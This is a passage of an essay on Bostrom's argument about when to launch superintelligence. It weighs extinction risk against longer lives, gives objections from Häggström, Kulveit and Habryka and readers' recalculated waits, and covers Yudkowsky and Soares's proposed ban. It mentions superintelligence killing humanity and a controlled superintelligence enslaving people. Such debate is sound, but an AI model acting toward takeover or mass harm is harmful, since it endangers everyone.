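The first half of the motto is easier to follow than the second. Competing companies will hurry towards AGI without encouragement, and the same competition makes it hard to stop when they get there. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead to take extra care, but he admits that any lead is now only a few months. If developers rush and then fail to pause, they will have given up years of earlier safety research and gained nothing in return.

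Bostrom is wary of government-imposed pauses. He worries that a ban with an exemption for national security would move the work into the military, and that a strictly enforced worldwide ban might become permanent. He also writes that his analysis doesn't, on its own, support any particular policy.

### Objections and replies

That disclaimer did not satisfy the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accused Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey", which means encouraging a bold conclusion while keeping a modest one to retreat to. If critics call the advice reckless, Bostrom can say he was only exploring one point of view. Häggström replied that a researcher is responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he leaves for later.

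Jan Kulveit, Bostrom's former colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, predicted on LessWrong that people would quote the paper this way. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. He said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, but thought it might be part of a more complex view. He also thought it was worth working out the implications of each part separately.

Häggström also complained that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. He suspects that ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and would think you were crazy for asking.

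Bostrom doesn't seem to have answered Häggström directly, but Kulveit had raised a similar objection, that the surgery comparison left out the patient's own wishes. Bostrom replied to Kulveit that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to explain the trade-offs. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation. But the comparison is persuasive partly because we imagine a patient who has agreed to the operation, and most of humanity has not. A permanent ban would also be imposed on people who never agreed to it, including some who are dying and would gladly take the risk.

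The longest argument was with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. He compared the paper's stance to that of someone who wants to stay alive no matter how many others die for it. He said earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked everything for the slimmest chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view has a distinguished history in philosophy, and that governments act more in line with it than with equal concern for everyone who might ever live, since they spend much more on comforts for present citizens than on preventing climate change.

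Habryka accepted this, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. His argument is the stronger one, since many participants in the psychologists' experiments found extinction uniquely bad even when it killed nobody.

Another reader tested how much a little concern for the future would matter. He took Bostrom's model with a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, and supposed that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. They would still expect to live 1,008 more years instead of 1,120, but the best wait would rise from eight months to eleven years. The risk at launch would fall from about 19 percent to 6. (The same reader found a misprint in Bostrom's results, where one wait of 14.3 years should be 31.4.)

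A total utilitarian would wait even longer. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, and a 0.1 percent yearly chance that some other danger destroys humanity, the best wait is 29 years. With no other dangers and a future of a billion years, it is 160 years. Much of the apparent conflict between Bostrom's 2003 and 2026 papers comes from the choice of whose lives to count.

One reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the risk could also stand for the share of people a launch would kill. On that reading, killing 97 percent of humanity for certain, so that the rest could live 1,400 years, would be as good as a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous, though it would at least leave survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that raising life expectancy doesn't make an option acceptable, and that picking people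 to kill might be worse than letting technology proceed, even if the numbers were the same.

Others complained that the model treats death as the worst possible outcome. If the people who control a superintelligence used it to enslave everyone else forever, a long life would be worse than death. Even a small chance of such a future could lower the acceptable risk considerably.

### Calling a halt for the sake of the same future

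Yudkowsky once wanted to reach the Singularity as fast as possible, but he now wants to stop the development of advanced AI. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, who leads the successor to Yudkowsky's original institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing centres needed to build it, and research into better algorithms.

They still hope for a transformed future. As Bostrom points out, their treaty would have no end date, but they seem to want superintelligence eventually. They suggest that people might first use genetic engineering to create a team of supergeniuses who could guide humanity safely through the transition. This plan is thoroughly transhumanist and slow, since the children would need about twenty years to grow up.

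Bostrom remarks that on their view, building superintelligence would be much worse than sentencing all of humanity to death, because Americans on death row live another 22 years on average and only 16 percent of death sentences end in execution.

But his results support a long halt if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger. In his model, which counts only existing people, it is best never to launch if the risk is 99 percent and never falls. If research removes a hundredth of the risk each year, the best wait is about 36 years, or 97 with a 3 percent discount rate. So people who care only about those now alive can still reach Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion if they believe that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone and that research will reduce this risk slowly.

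In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, posted on LessWrong on 30 November 2026, wolajacy (2026) reversed the book's title, much as Bostrom had, writing that "if no one builds it, everyone dies". wolajacy also wrote that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. The post's main argument is that a pause would frighten away the investors whose huge spending is driving AI forward. Progress would then depend on Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, and restarting would be difficult.

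If a pause really were permanent, a total utilitarian should worry about it too, because humanity would lose nearly everything it might have become. But wolajacy expects chips to keep improving, which suggests that a pause would be long but temporary. A thirty-year delay would deprive many people now over fifty of their chance at a much longer life. On Bostrom's 2003 argument, it would matter far less than a permanent pause, because it would take only thirty years from a future of a billion.
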